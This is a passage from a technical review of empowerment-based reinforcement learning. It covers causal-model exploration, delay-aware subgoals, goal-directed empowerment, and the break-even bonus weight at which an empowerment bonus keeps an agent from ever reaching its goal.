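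However, this argument supports the policy for effective empowerment, which did worse in the experiment. It also covers only the next step, while the task takes many steps. Schneider and colleagues call it an open question whether the argument carries over from skills to ordinary policies. A simpler explanation for the result is that highly empowered cells in a maze tend to be close to all the others, as Klyubin and colleagues found. An agent that heads for these cells is near the goal on average, and the curves average over every goal.

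Pre-training could be a handicap for some goals without this showing in that average. Suppose the agent starts at the left end of the corridor and the goal is at that end. The pre-trained agent walks away from the goal and has to unlearn the habit. Task reward eventually corrects the habit, but only after the agent comes across the goal.

Fine-tuning can also erase the initial policy too early. Schneider and colleagues reward randomness in the policy during both phases so that the agent keeps exploring. Until a REINFORCE agent first reaches the goal, every return is zero, so only this bonus changes the policy. It pushes the action probabilities towards being equal, gradually erasing what the agent learned in the first phase, especially when the goal is hard to find.

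Actor-critic methods have another problem because their critic was trained to predict empowerment rewards. At the start of the task, it predicts far more reward than the agent receives, and its errors can damage the policy, a kind of forgetting that earlier researchers reported. In the PPO runs, though, starting the second phase with a fresh critic gave about the same performance as keeping the old one.

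### Exploring to improve a causal model

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, discard the exploring policy and keep a model of the environment. Their method, Empowerment through Causal Learning (ECL), has three stages:

1. The agent collects transitions and trains a *dense* model, which predicts each state variable from all the others and the action. It then learns a *causal mask*, a table of zeros and ones that records which variables and actions affect which. One version of ECL tests whether leaving a variable out makes the prediction worse. Another version penalises the number of ones. The agent also learns to predict task reward from the variables that the mask keeps.
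2. An exploration policy looks for situations where empowerment is higher under the masked model than under the dense model. The new data improve the mask and the reward model, and the two kinds of update alternate.
3. The agent plans for the task. It draws many action sequences, predicts their rewards with the learned models, keeps the best ones and draws new sequences close to them. The reward in this stage is task reward plus a curiosity bonus.

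The first two stages depend partly on the task. The exploring policy doesn't pursue task reward, but the environment must still provide it so that the agent can learn the reward model.

The exploration signal also differs somewhat from empowerment. In theory, it is the difference between empowerment under the masked model and under the dense one, but Cao and colleagues keep only the KL divergence between the two models' predictions and drop the terms that measure how varied the next states are. If an agent can push a box anywhere and both models predict the result perfectly, the agent has plenty of control but the divergence is zero. The signal is high where the models' predictions differ, so it works much like the disagreement bonus that Dai and colleagues used as a baseline. In an ablation on three image-based control tasks, the signal based on the difference did better than plain empowerment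 under the masked model.

Cao and colleagues tested ECL with four random seeds in three environments with explicit state variables. In the chemical environment, the agent matches ten objects to goal colours, and the objects influence one another through hidden links. In the physical environment, heavier objects push lighter ones around a small grid. In the third, a simulated robot arm has to reach, pick up or stack objects among distractors. The baselines included two networks that use every variable and three causal methods. The baseline most similar to ECL is CDL, which finds causal links with the same independence test but has no empowerment phase. ECL with that test earned the highest reward in all three environments. The version with the sparsity penalty only matched CDL.

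The evidence on sample efficiency is again mostly curves. In the chemical tasks, the planning policy settled after roughly 400 episodes, or at most 20,000 steps, but learning the model had taken 500,000 training steps. On the hardest set of hidden links, ECL's prediction accuracy peaked at 600,000 steps and was about equal to CDL's at 500,000, which was CDL's budget. The causal links that ECL found there were somewhat more accurate than CDL's, with an F1 score of 0.97 against 0.94, but another baseline, GRADER, scored 0.98. The F1 score penalises both missing and false links and is 1 for a perfect answer. On the two easier sets, CDL already scored 0.99 or better, which left little room for improvement.

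The empowerment phase probably contributed little to ECL's performance, at least in the chemical tasks. When Cao and colleagues set the weight of the curiosity bonus to zero, ECL's reward fell to about the level of CDL. Most of ECL's lead therefore comes from this third-stage bonus, not from empowerment. The bonus rewards the agent for reaching states that the dense model predicts better than the masked one. It stays on at full weight throughout the task, so ECL doesn't fully escape the conflict between bonus and task, and setting the weight too high made learning unstable.

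A different ablation supports separate phases in general. An agent that learned the causal model and the task at the same time earned less reward and was less stable, which would presumably hold for other exploration signals too. A drawback of separate phases is heavy data collection, which Cao and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

### Subgoals with delayed effects

ECL assumes that an action takes effect at the next step. *DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the latest method in this line, drops that assumption. In its version of a two-dimensional Minecraft game, wood or stone appears several steps after the agent gathers it, and the delay varies at random. Making iron requires a long chain of such actions, from collecting wood and stone to building an axe and smelting ore.

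In each round, the agent gathers data with the policies it already has, learns which variables affect which others and after how long, and then trains a separate policy for each newly discovered subgoal, such as having a stick. Once a policy succeeds more than half the time, later policies can use it. The rounds continue until the task itself is one of the subgoals. Empowerment and task learning therefore alternate, but each variable the agent learns to control has its own policy, so learning to make an axe need not overwrite how to collect wood.

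While training the policy for variable $S^i$, the agent maximises *delay-aware empowerment*,

$$\mathcal{E}^i(s_t) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{\tau_{\max}} w_{i,\tau}\; I\big(S^i_{t+\tau};\,o \mid s_t\big),$$

where $o$ is the subgoal or action that the policy chooses and $w_{i,\tau}$ is the learned probability that the effect takes $\tau$ steps. Like discounted empowerment, this is a weighted sum over horizons. The weights come from experience, however, so if sticks usually appear after three steps, the third horizon counts most. There is no maximum over action distributions, so this is effective empowerment over a single variable.

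The training rule multiplies the empowerment estimate by the gradient of $\log \pi_i(o \mid s_t)$. The agent computes this estimate from a sampled choice and its predicted result, so a choice with a more distinctive result can get a larger update. If the estimate depended only on the state, as the definition suggests, the updates for different choices would cancel out on average and the policy would learn nothing from them.

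Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of removing empowerment on one task, collecting silver ore, with a maximum delay of four steps. On a scale where 1 is best, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.83 for making a stone axe and from 0.99 to 0.93 for collecting the ore. Three easier subgoals stayed at 0.98 or above. Empowerment seems to help with the harder steps, but the evidence is thin. The standard deviation for the axe was 0.17, about as large as the drop, and the test used only the mildest level of randomness in the delays.

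The full method beat the other hierarchical methods in most settings, and its lead grew as the delays became longer and more variable. One of them, CDHRL, did slightly better at making iron when delays were short and fairly predictable. The full method needs discrete state variables with clear meanings, such as whether the agent has wood, so it can't yet work from images.

### Learning what to notice

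An agent can also keep only its state representation. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study the representations of observations that agents learn as a by-product of learning skills. As in the method of Ji and colleagues, a classifier uses the starting state $s_0$ and a later state $s^+$ to guess which skill $z$ the agent ran. Bastankhah and colleagues encode the two states separately, so the classifier becomes $q(z \mid \phi(s_0), \psi(s^+))$. The *forward* representation $\phi$ groups states from which the agent can do the same things, and the *backward* representation $\psi$ groups states that the agent reaches in the same way.

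A state's forward and backward representations can differ sharply. Suppose a door is locked or unlocked at random, and the agent arrives in front of it by the same route either way. The two states have the same backward representation, but their forward representations differ because the agent can only go through the door when it is unlocked.

Both representations can ignore irrelevant features. Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into parts that the agent controls, parts that it doesn't control but that affect what it can do, and noise, which it doesn't control and which doesn't affect what it can do. The noise carries no information about which skill the agent ran, so reacting to it can't raise empowerment. They prove that some empowerment-maximising set of skills ignores the noise. Other optimal sets may react to it, so the result for the representations also assumes that the agent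 picks the simplest optimal policies and the simplest encoders.

In the experiments, they added noise to a point moving through a maze, a four-legged robot and a kitchen that the agent sees through images. They learned the representation with METRA, a skill-learning method. METRA's original objective was a different measure of distance, and they rely on later work showing that it is equivalent to a mutual-information objective. In all three environments, the representation varied at least roughly a thousand times more with real state variables than with noise. They then froze it and trained an agent on top of it with ordinary task reward. This agent got considerably more reward than one that learned from the raw, noisy state.

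Because the representation is frozen, training on the task can't erase or add anything to it. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the backward representation distinguishes all the states of the parts of the world that matter for control if those parts are deterministic and any two of their states can be reached from some common state in exactly $n$ steps. They also show that without such conditions, even both representations together can miss something relevant.

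A more basic limit applies when the reward depends on something that has no effect on control. Suppose a robot earns a reward for pressing a button only while a lamp is green, and the lamp doesn't affect how the robot or the button moves. A representation trained only for control may leave out the lamp, and if it stays frozen, the robot can never learn when to press. Fine-tuning the representation would let it learn about the lamp, but could also erase what it learned in the first phase.

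## Maximising empowerment subject to a required level of reward

An agent can maximise empowerment while meeting a required level of task reward. For each state, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2020), in *Goal-directed Empowerment*, calculate how much control an agent has if the actions it considers there must, on average, be good enough for the task. Their main aim was to measure how much empowerment an agent loses by pursuing a goal, not to speed up learning.

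### The constrained channel

The starting point is $h$-step empowerment, the capacity of the channel from a sequence $\mathbf{a}$ of $h$ actions to the state $S'$ that follows the last one. *Goal-directed empowerment* (GDE) is the same capacity with fewer distributions to choose from:

$$\mathcal{E}^h_{\bar Q}(s) = \max_{p(\mathbf{a})} I(\mathbf{A};S'\mid s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[Q(s,\mathbf{A})\big] \ge \bar Q_s.$$

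Here $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the expected task reward over the $h$ steps plus the reward expected from acting optimally afterwards. The threshold $\bar Q_s$ is the required level for the average of $Q$, so the distribution can include a bad sequence if good ones make up for it. The $Q$ values come from solving the task beforehand with ordinary value iteration.

Each state has its own threshold because a single threshold can be too strict in some states and too loose in others. For example, if every step gives a reward of −1 and the requirement is an average value of at least −10, no action sequence meets the requirement from a cell 15 steps from the goal. From a cell three steps away, almost any short sequence meets it, so the requirement has no effect.

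Information theorists call this problem the *capacity–cost function*, the highest rate at which a sender can transmit when its average cost, such as transmission power, must stay below a limit. Li, Andrei and colleagues (2025) note in *Computing Capacity-Cost Functions for Continuous Channels in Wasserstein Space* that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm converges to the global optimum for finite channels. GDE fits this form exactly if the cost of a sequence is its regret, $V^*(s) - Q(s,\mathbf{a})$, where $V^*(s)$ is the optimal task value of the state. This cost is never negative because no sequence can beat the optimal policy.

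### The Lagrangian and the update

Catenacci Volpi and Polani turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with two multipliers:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(\mathbf{A};S'\mid s) + \lambda\Big(1-\sum_{\mathbf{a}}p(\mathbf{a})\Big) + \mu_s\Big(\sum_{\mathbf{a}}p(\mathbf{a})\,Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \bar Q_s\Big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\mu_s \ge 0$ enforces the threshold. Setting the derivative for each sequence to zero gives

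$$d_{\mathbf{a}} + \mu_s\,Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \text{constant},$$

where $d_{\mathbf{a}}$ is the Blahut–Arimoto score for distinctive results. At the optimum, every sequence that the distribution uses has the same total. A sequence with a lower task value can therefore stay in use only if its results are more distinctive.

The algorithm starts from equal probabilities and repeats

$$p_k(\mathbf{a}) \;\propto\; p_{k-1}(\mathbf{a})\,\exp\big(d_{\mathbf{a}} + \mu_s\,Q(s,\mathbf{a})\big)$$

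until the estimate of the mutual information stops moving. With single actions, this is nearly the inner step of the joint objective of Leibfried and colleagues, with $\mu$ in place of $\alpha/\beta$. The difference is in the value of the future. Their inner step uses the combined value of reward and empowerment, while $Q$ contains only the task.

The threshold determines $\mu_s$:

- If the distribution that maximises ordinary empowerment already meets the threshold, $\mu_s$ is 0 and GDE equals ordinary empowerment.
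- If it does not, $\mu_s$ is positive, and one has to search numerically for the value at which the average task value equals the threshold.
- If the threshold is higher than the value of the best sequence, there is no solution.

The last case can arise even when the threshold is no higher than $V^*(s)$, because the sequences are open-loop. An agent that slips on the first action still takes the planned second action, while the optimal policy would adjust. Where slips matter, the best sequence is therefore worth slightly less than $V^*(s)$.

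### The effect of μ in one cell

On the dry grid, each action from an open cell leads to a different outcome, so the algorithm finishes after one round, and the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{\mu Q(s,a)}$. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is several cells to the north. Stepping north is best, staying put is worse by 1, and the other three moves are worse by 2. If the goal is to the north-east, north and east tie for best, staying put is worse by 1, and the other two moves are worse by 2. The table gives one-step GDE and the average regret of the chosen actions.

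| μ | Goal straight ahead | Goal on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 bits, regret 1.40 | 2.32 bits, regret 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.79 bits, regret 0.67 | 1.90 bits, regret 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.14 bits, regret 0.02 | 1.07 bits, regret 0.01 |

At μ = 0 the task term disappears and the values match classical empowerment. As μ grows, probability moves to the actions that are best for the task. When the goal is straight ahead, there is only one such action and GDE falls to zero, whereas a goal on the diagonal leaves two equally good actions, so GDE never falls below 1 bit. Regret goes to zero in both cases.

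A larger μ puts more weight on the task and less on empowerment, which is the reverse of the bonus weight β.

### Why climbing GDE does not reach the goal

An agent driven by classical empowerment moves to whichever next state has the highest empowerment. An agent that did the same with GDE would not necessarily make progress on its task because, as Catenacci Volpi and Polani explain, GDE reflects how many sufficiently good options a state offers, not how good they are.

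The table shows how little guidance that gives. The values depend on the direction of the goal but not on its distance. An open cell 50 steps away scores the same as one 5 steps away if the goal is in the same direction from both, because each is judged against the best the agent can do from that cell. At μ = 1, an agent climbing GDE would even prefer to leave the direct line to the goal, since cells beside that line have 1.90 bits and cells on it have 1.79.

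### A separate policy, computed in one pass

Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore build a second quantity for choosing actions. For each next state $s'$, they take the distribution that achieves its GDE, $\mathcal{E}_\mu(s')$, and compute the average task value $\bar Q_\mu(s')$ of the sequences drawn from it. The score of an action is

$$Q_{\text{GDE}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \mu\,\bar Q_\mu(s') + \mathcal{E}_\mu(s')\Big],$$

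and the agent takes the action with the highest score. A next state can score well because it offers many fairly good options or because it offers a few excellent ones. The distribution over sequences is used only to score states. The agent never draws its actions from it, and its policy is deterministic.

The task value covers everything up to the goal, but the score includes empowerment only from the next state, over a horizon of $h$ steps, so the agent doesn't consider how much control it will have later on its route.

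The formula multiplies all later reward by μ, but not the immediate reward $R$. At μ = 0.25, a reward now counts four times as much as the same reward one step later, and at a very large μ, the immediate reward hardly counts. This makes almost no difference in these grids, where every step has the same penalty, and a large μ gives the optimal policy. In a task where one action gives a much larger immediate reward than another, the policy could stay suboptimal however large μ became. Multiplying $R$ by μ as well would fix this.

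### The recursion that oscillated

A single pass is unusual, since the standard way to combine present and future is to solve a Bellman equation. Catenacci Volpi and Polani first tried an iterative version. Each round computed the current policy's action values, recomputed GDE from them, and derived a new policy from GDE. At a fixed point, the new policy would have had the same action values that were used to compute GDE.

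The iteration settled into an oscillation, and they could not construct a self-consistent version, so they kept two separate value functions. The optimal task value $Q^*$ expresses the goal and never changes, while $Q_{\text{GDE}}$ is used only to select actions. They call the method exact when the input is $Q^*$ and approximate for other value functions.

They do not explain the oscillation, but one plausible cause is that the task has no discounting. If the policy in one round is to stand still in a well-connected cell, the agent loses 1 per step forever, so the cell's task value becomes very low and the next round's policy leaves for the goal. The cell's value then rises again, because an agent there can expect to reach the goal soon, and the policy may return to standing still in the round after that.

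Leibfried and colleagues' value iteration converges to a unique solution because every part of their calculation maximises the same discounted sum of reward and empowerment over the same distribution of actions.

GDE uses one distribution to measure the available control over $h$ steps and a different, deterministic policy to act. No single objective covers both, so the usual proof doesn't apply. Discounting would keep the total penalty for standing still finite but would not provide a common objective.

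The joint objective has a unique solution but measures only one-step empowerment, which the agent can obtain only by acting randomly. The GDE policy can account for empowerment over several steps and still be deterministic.

### The 9 × 9 grid

Catenacci Volpi and Polani's first experiment tests the two extremes of μ. The agent moves north, east, south or west, or stays put, in a 9 × 9 grid with walls. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Moving into a wall leaves the agent in place. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode. The horizon is two steps, so the agent has 25 possible action sequences from each cell.

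They use the same μ in every cell and let the thresholds follow from it. They considered requiring every cell to stay within a fixed margin of a reference value, but the dynamics vary so much between cells that the resulting thresholds would be hard to compare. The regret at the two higher settings below is not reported directly, but can be calculated from the average values.

| μ | Average task value of the sequences | Average regret | Behaviour of the policy |
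|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.40 | 1.78 | Same as pure empowerment maximisation |
| 0.25 | −8.08 | about 1.5 | Always reaches the goal, through highly empowered cells where possible |
| 128 | −6.63 | about 0 | Same as the optimal task policy |

Two-step GDE averages 1.93 bits per cell at μ = 0, where it equals full empowerment. This is well below the 3.70 bits of an open cell on a dry grid because of the slips and walls. At μ = 128, GDE is zero in most cells, but four cells keep about 0.4 bits because more than one action sequence there is good enough.

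Surprisingly few cells keep any options, since an agent that has to go both north and east could seemingly do either first. But in most places the slips make one order slightly better than the other. At μ = 128, a difference of only 0.05 steps multiplies the relative weight of the better sequence by about 600 in every round, so the algorithm settles on that sequence even though the other is nearly as good.

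The regret of 1.78 is for a hypothetical agent that follows a two-step action sequence drawn from the distribution and then heads for the goal optimally. Two moves that make no progress on average would waste about two steps, which is close to 1.78. The actual empowerment-maximising policy, at μ = 0, climbs to a cell with locally maximal empowerment and stays there, incurring a penalty of 1 per step indefinitely. The regret therefore measures the reward lost by briefly keeping options open in each cell, and it greatly understates the loss from never committing to the goal.

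### What a bit of commitment costs

Plotting average GDE against average regret for many values of μ gives a rising curve. Both quantities are close to zero at large μ, and the curve reaches 1.93 bits at a regret of 1.78 when μ = 0. Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the height of the curve as the empowerment that remains when the agent performs at a given level, and the distance from there up to 1.93 bits as the empowerment it has invested in its goal. On this grid, committing fully to the goal gives up nearly all of the 1.93 bits and saves 1.78 steps on average.

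The empowerment lost for each step of regret avoided varies along the curve. Li and colleagues note that the multiplier in a capacity–cost problem is the slope of the curve. For GDE, this means that at a given μ, accepting one more step of regret adds about μ nats of empowerment. At μ = 0 the curve is flat, so the first improvements in task performance reduce empowerment very little. At μ = 0.25 the slope is still only 0.36 bits per step, so moving there from μ = 0 saves about 0.3 steps and loses roughly 0.06 bits. Saving the remaining 1.5 steps or so loses about 1.8 bits, and the loss per step is highest just before full commitment.

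In this grid, the policy at μ = 0.25 always reaches the goal with hardly any loss in average GDE. However, the curve weights all cells equally, including those the agent doesn't visit on its way, so it understates how much the cells near the goal matter to an agent that is about to finish.

Using the same μ in every cell also determines how a limit on average regret is divided among the states, an effect the paper does not discuss. Catenacci Volpi and Polani reject a single threshold on the average over all states because it would not specify this division. But when one maximises average GDE subject to a limit on average regret, the Lagrangian has one multiplier for all the states and splits into a separate problem for each. The agent then gives up options in cells where keeping them would greatly reduce reward, and keeps them where the reduction would be small.

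A bit of GDE may also be useless to the agent. The constraint removes options that reduce reward too much but keeps every option that doesn't reduce it. If the agent could choose the colour of a lamp while it walked, that choice would add to its GDE even if no task depended on the colour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves a similar result for ordinary empowerment. An interface that controls many irrelevant things can have higher empowerment, by an arbitrarily large margin, than one that lets a person reach every goal they might have. A requirement on task reward would not rule out such an interface unless using the irrelevant controls reduced reward too much.

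### Why options narrow near the goal

In a larger 23 × 23 maze, with μ = 1 and a two-step horizon, GDE was lower along straight lines of cells that led through the middle of three rooms towards the goal, for the reason given in the one-cell example above. Only one direction is clearly best on such a line, while two are about equally good beside it. Cells next to walls also had lower values, as they do with ordinary empowerment.

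GDE fell further as the agent got closer to the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani explain that a distant agent still has several routes that are good enough, while one that is nearly there has to be precise. Distance made no difference on the dry floor, so the effect must come from the slips. Far from the goal, a sidestep adds little to the expected number of steps, because the agent will probably slip off the direct line at some point anyway, but closer in it adds more. On an open floor with the same slips, being one cell to the side of the direct line adds about 0.85 steps for an optimal agent when the goal is three cells ahead, 1.0 when it is two ahead and 1.25 when it is one ahead. With the same μ everywhere, a sidestep that adds more steps gets a lower probability, so fewer distinct outcomes remain.

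A constraint on reward does not remove the conflict between empowerment and the task, because the cells the agent must cross to finish are often those where meeting the requirement leaves it the fewest options. At small μ, the GDE policy sometimes stops before the goal, for instance at the entrance to a narrow tunnel.

### Choosing a threshold instead of a weight

The main advantage of a constraint is that the designer can set a level of performance directly, but the experiments don't use it. Instead, the designer picks the weight μ and finds out afterwards what level of performance it gives. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in communication problems, where the final cost under a fixed multiplier is unknown until the run is over. The usual remedy is to repeat the whole calculation with different multipliers until the cost is right.

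They instead use *dual ascent*, which adjusts the multiplier during the run. Applied to GDE, it would raise μ whenever the average task value was below the threshold and lower it, but never below zero, whenever the value was above. Each state would then need only one run.

*CIM* (2022) uses a similar rule for learning agents in sparse-reward control tasks. The agent maximises an intrinsic objective while keeping its expected task return above a floor, and the multiplier on the task grows as long as the return is below the floor. *CIM* applies the requirement to the policy the agent follows, whereas GDE applies it to hypothetical action sequences followed by optimal behaviour. A GDE agent can therefore meet its requirement in every state it visits and still never finish the task, because it can keep postponing the optimal behaviour that the calculation assumes.

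### Small worlds and a known model

The evidence for GDE comes only from grid worlds. The largest grid was 23 × 23, and the longest horizon was four steps, which already means 625 action sequences in every cell. The algorithm needs the transition probabilities and the solved task in advance. Because the agent already has the optimal policy, it doesn't need an empowerment bonus to find the goal, so the experiments can't show whether GDE would help an agent learn. Catenacci Volpi and Polani study planning, not learning. They expect the benefit to be robustness, for example when the goal moves after the agent has set out.

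They leave continuous and partially observed worlds to future work. Empowerment can be defined on what an agent senses, so the difficulty with partial observation comes from the task, whose optimal value depends on states the agent can't see. For continuous actions, the method of Li and colleagues is one candidate. It replaces the table of probabilities with a set of sample inputs and moves them in the direction that improves the trade-off. The method has been tried on models of radio channels, and it still requires knowing how inputs affect outputs.

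The group's later work on learning agents returned to a weighted bonus. *Object Empowerment* (Rasheed, 2026), a doctoral thesis supervised by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, adds empowerment over an object to the task reward in grid worlds and in MiniHack, a set of small environments based on the game *NetHack*. Its topics for future work include learning empowerment from interaction, reducing the computation, and moving to continuous and robotic domains.

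## When keeping options open stops the agent from finishing

An agent that values keeping its options open can know the shortest path to a goal and still never reach it. Goal-directed empowerment (GDE) is the most control an agent can have while its actions stay good enough for the task, and agents that use it fail in this way when the goal weight μ is small. Agents that add an empowerment bonus to their task reward also fail in this way when the bonus is too large, and an inequality gives the threshold.

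### The break-even weight

Suppose an agent stands next to the goal. If it finishes, it receives a task reward of $R$ and the episode ends. If it waits, it receives a bonus of $\beta e$, where $e$ is the empowerment of its cell, and faces the same choice on the next step. Waiting for ever is worth

$$\beta e + \gamma\beta e + \gamma^2\beta e + \dots = \frac{\beta e}{1-\gamma},$$

so waiting beats finishing when

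$$\beta > \frac{(1-\gamma)R}{e}.$$

An open cell on the dry floor has empowerment $e = \ln 5 = 1.61$ nats. With a goal reward of $R = 1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, any empowerment weight β above about 0.006 keeps the agent from finishing. At that threshold, the bonus is 0.01 per step, a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal.

No value of β makes the agent wait for a while and then finish. Finishing one step later is worth $\beta e + \gamma R$, which exceeds $R$ under the same condition, $\beta e > (1-\gamma)R$. An agent that gains from delaying one step faces the same choice at the next step, so it delays again.

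| Discount factor γ | Largest β at which the agent finishes ($R = 1$) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.062 |
| 0.95 | 0.031 |
| 0.99 | 0.0062 |
| 0.999 | 0.00062 |

A distant goal needs a high γ, or its reward hardly counts, but a high γ also makes waiting more valuable. Without discounting, any positive β is large enough to stop the agent from finishing.

The agent's distance from the goal barely affects the threshold. Ten steps across open floor leave it unchanged, because the agent collects the same bonus while walking as while waiting. If those ten steps lead through a corridor, where the agent can only step forward, step back or stay, the threshold falls from 0.0062 to 0.0060. Nearly all of what the agent gives up by finishing is the bonus it would have collected afterward.

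A penalty for each step is a much stronger incentive to finish than a single reward at the end. If each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal, the agent waits only if $\beta e$ exceeds 1, so β can be as high as 0.62. The can-and-picker agents of Rasheed and colleagues received such a penalty, and they still finished with weights of 0.07 to 0.09.

Unlike a curiosity bonus that fades as a place becomes familiar, empowerment can keep the agent in an open cell indefinitely, because the cell offers the same five outcomes on every visit. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a persistent intrinsic reward can bias a trained policy away from the optimal one. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* warns that a plain empowerment reward can keep an agent in highly empowered states,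 and proposes a bonus that does not penalise leaving them.

### Waiting for the last moment

Most experiments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps $T$. If β is above the break-even weight, an agent that knows how many steps remain will wait until the last one and then finish. With $T = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting reduces the goal reward from 1 to 0.37. The agent still succeeds in every episode, so the success rate would not reveal the delay.

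*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case, the Last Moment problem. An agent can stay in state A for no reward, or jump to state B for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to stay for $T-1$ steps and jump on the last. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left cannot do this, so its best option is to stay in A.

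The empowerment bonus has a similar effect on an agent that cannot observe the time step, because the agent has to use the same action probabilities at every step. With $T = 100$, $\beta = 0.01$ and no discounting, the best such agent has about a 0.6% chance of finishing at each step, so it completes only 45% of its episodes.

The learning algorithm can also remove the deadline. Pardo and colleagues advise that when a time limit exists only to make training easier, the algorithm should value the last state as if the episode continued. This works for a robot that has to keep walking. But when the bonus is above the break-even weight, valuing the last state this way brings back the infinite sum of bonuses, and the agent never finishes.

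In one experiment, a per-step reward for staying alive stopped a simulated robot from making progress. The robot, trained with PPO without discounting and without time as an input, learned to stay in place and collect the reward.

### When control survives the goal

The conflict depends on how much control the agent has after it finishes. Suppose the goal is in a dead end on the dry floor, where empowerment is 0.69 nats instead of 1.61, and $\gamma = 0.99$ as before.

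| What happens at the goal | The agent finishes if β is below |
|---|---|
| The agent earns 1 and the episode ends | 0.0062 |
| The agent earns 1 once and can then leave | 1.09 |
| The agent earns 1 for every step it spends there | 1.09 |
| The goal is on open floor and the episode continues | No limit |

If the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, the agent loses only $0.92\beta$ for each step it spends in the dead end. The threshold is about 175 times higher than when reaching the goal ends the episode. On open floor, the agent loses no empowerment by finishing, so there is no conflict.

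In Dai and colleagues' work, robot arms earned a reward for every step they held a box up, which made a conflict between empowerment and task reward much less likely than a single reward at the end would have.

The same problem occurs without empowerment in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents whose learned reward was always positive did not complete their tasks. Agents whose reward was always negative learned to finish simple tasks even when the reward contained no information about the expert, because finishing stopped the penalties. Empowerment is never negative, so an empowerment bonus has the same bias as an always positive reward.

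One remedy from that field is to give a separate reward to the state that follows the end of an episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes an algorithm that learns this reward and so removes the bias towards avoiding or seeking the end of the episode. For an empowerment agent, the equivalent would be to keep giving it $\beta e$ after it reaches the goal, as if it still had control.

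A bias towards long or short episodes can also make an agent look better than it is, which *DERAIL* (2020) points out happens in tasks where the bias matches the objective. Hopper and Humanoid end an episode when the robot falls, so any positive bonus rewards staying upright. This probably explains little of ACIE's gains on the two robots, since its bonus was so small, but it is another reason to test empowerment on tasks that an agent has to finish.

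### Stopping at a tunnel

A GDE agent does not add up its future bonuses, so the break-even formula does not apply to it directly. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested the agent on a 12 × 12 grid where the shortest route to a goal at the edge led through a narrow tunnel and every other route was considerably longer. The horizon was four steps, and each step had a reward of −1.

| Goal weight μ | Average task value over all cells | Behaviour |
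|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −14.61 | Stops at the entrance to the tunnel |
| 0.04 | −14.49 | Stops one cell inside |
| 0.17 | −13.88 | Reaches the goal from every cell |

The GDE policy scores each possible next cell by its GDE plus μ times its average task value. One step of progress raises the task value by about 1, which adds about μ to the score, so the agent moves forward only if GDE drops by no more than about μ. At μ = 0.03, a drop of 0.05 nats is enough to stop it. GDE falls as the agent moves into the tunnel because the tunnel restricts movement to a single line.

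The GDE policy stops here partly because it looks only one step ahead when it compares cells. Suppose an agent instead maximises discounted task reward plus β times empowerment, and must pass through a ten-cell tunnel to earn a reward of 1 on open floor beyond. It loses about 0.51 nats of empowerment at each of the ten steps in the tunnel, but still goes through if β is below about 0.18. If reaching the goal ended the episode, the limit would again be about 0.006, so the end of the episode would deter this agent far more than the tunnel does.

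The average task value differs by only 0.73 steps between μ = 0.03 and μ = 0.17, even though one agent stops short of the goal and the other always reaches it. As in the 9 × 9 grid, the average does not account for an agent standing still indefinitely.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stop as a refusal to commit fully, either to the current goal or to an unexpected new one. The agent waits where it could still pursue either, and a larger μ makes it behave as if it were more confident in the current goal. This interpretation is reasonable, but the calculation includes neither a second goal nor the probability that one will appear. They also say that GDE is not meant to solve problems with uncertain goals optimally.

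### Choosing late between two goals

In another experiment, Catenacci Volpi and Polani gave the agent two goals in a 13 × 13 grid. One lay behind penalty cells, where the penalty for entering was 1.5 instead of 1, and the other behind noisy cells, where the agent slipped with probability 0.2 instead of 0.01. The horizon was again four steps.

At μ = 10.2, the agent crossed the noisy cells, as the optimal policy for the task does. At μ = 6.7, it accepted a penalty and went to the other goal to avoid losing control.

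The GDE policy does not multiply the immediate reward by μ, which may also have contributed to that choice. The extra penalty for entering a penalty cell counts as 3.35 when the cell is further ahead but only 0.5 when the agent is about to enter it. An agent next to a penalty cell is therefore too willing to step onto it, regardless of what it would lose in the noisy cells.

The reported average task values, −4.84 at μ = 10.2 and −6.88 at μ = 6.7, do not fit the formula either. Four steps can reach at most 41 cells, so GDE cannot exceed ln 41, or 3.7 nats. At μ = 6.7, that can make up for a loss of at most about 0.6 steps of task value, but the reported loss is about two. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, which would not affect the routes.

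Both agents chose between the goals as late as they could. They walked up a column in the middle of the grid, where GDE was high because sequences leading to either goal were good enough, and turned off only where the routes had to separate. However, the agent at μ = 10.2 behaved like the optimal policy and used the same column, so keeping both goals open did not reduce reward, at least on the way to the noisy goal. The experiment is therefore not evidence that an agent should give up reward to delay its choice.

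Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare this to a result from control theory in which the task alone makes it best to choose late. Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, imagines a drunken spider that can go home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. Far from the water, random swaying may carry it to either side, so steering towards one route too soon would waste effort.

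The simplest case is a point on a line that must end at +1 or −1 and pays half the square of its steering effort. If $x$ is its position, $\tau$ the time left and $\nu$ the strength of the noise, Kappen's method gives the best steering as

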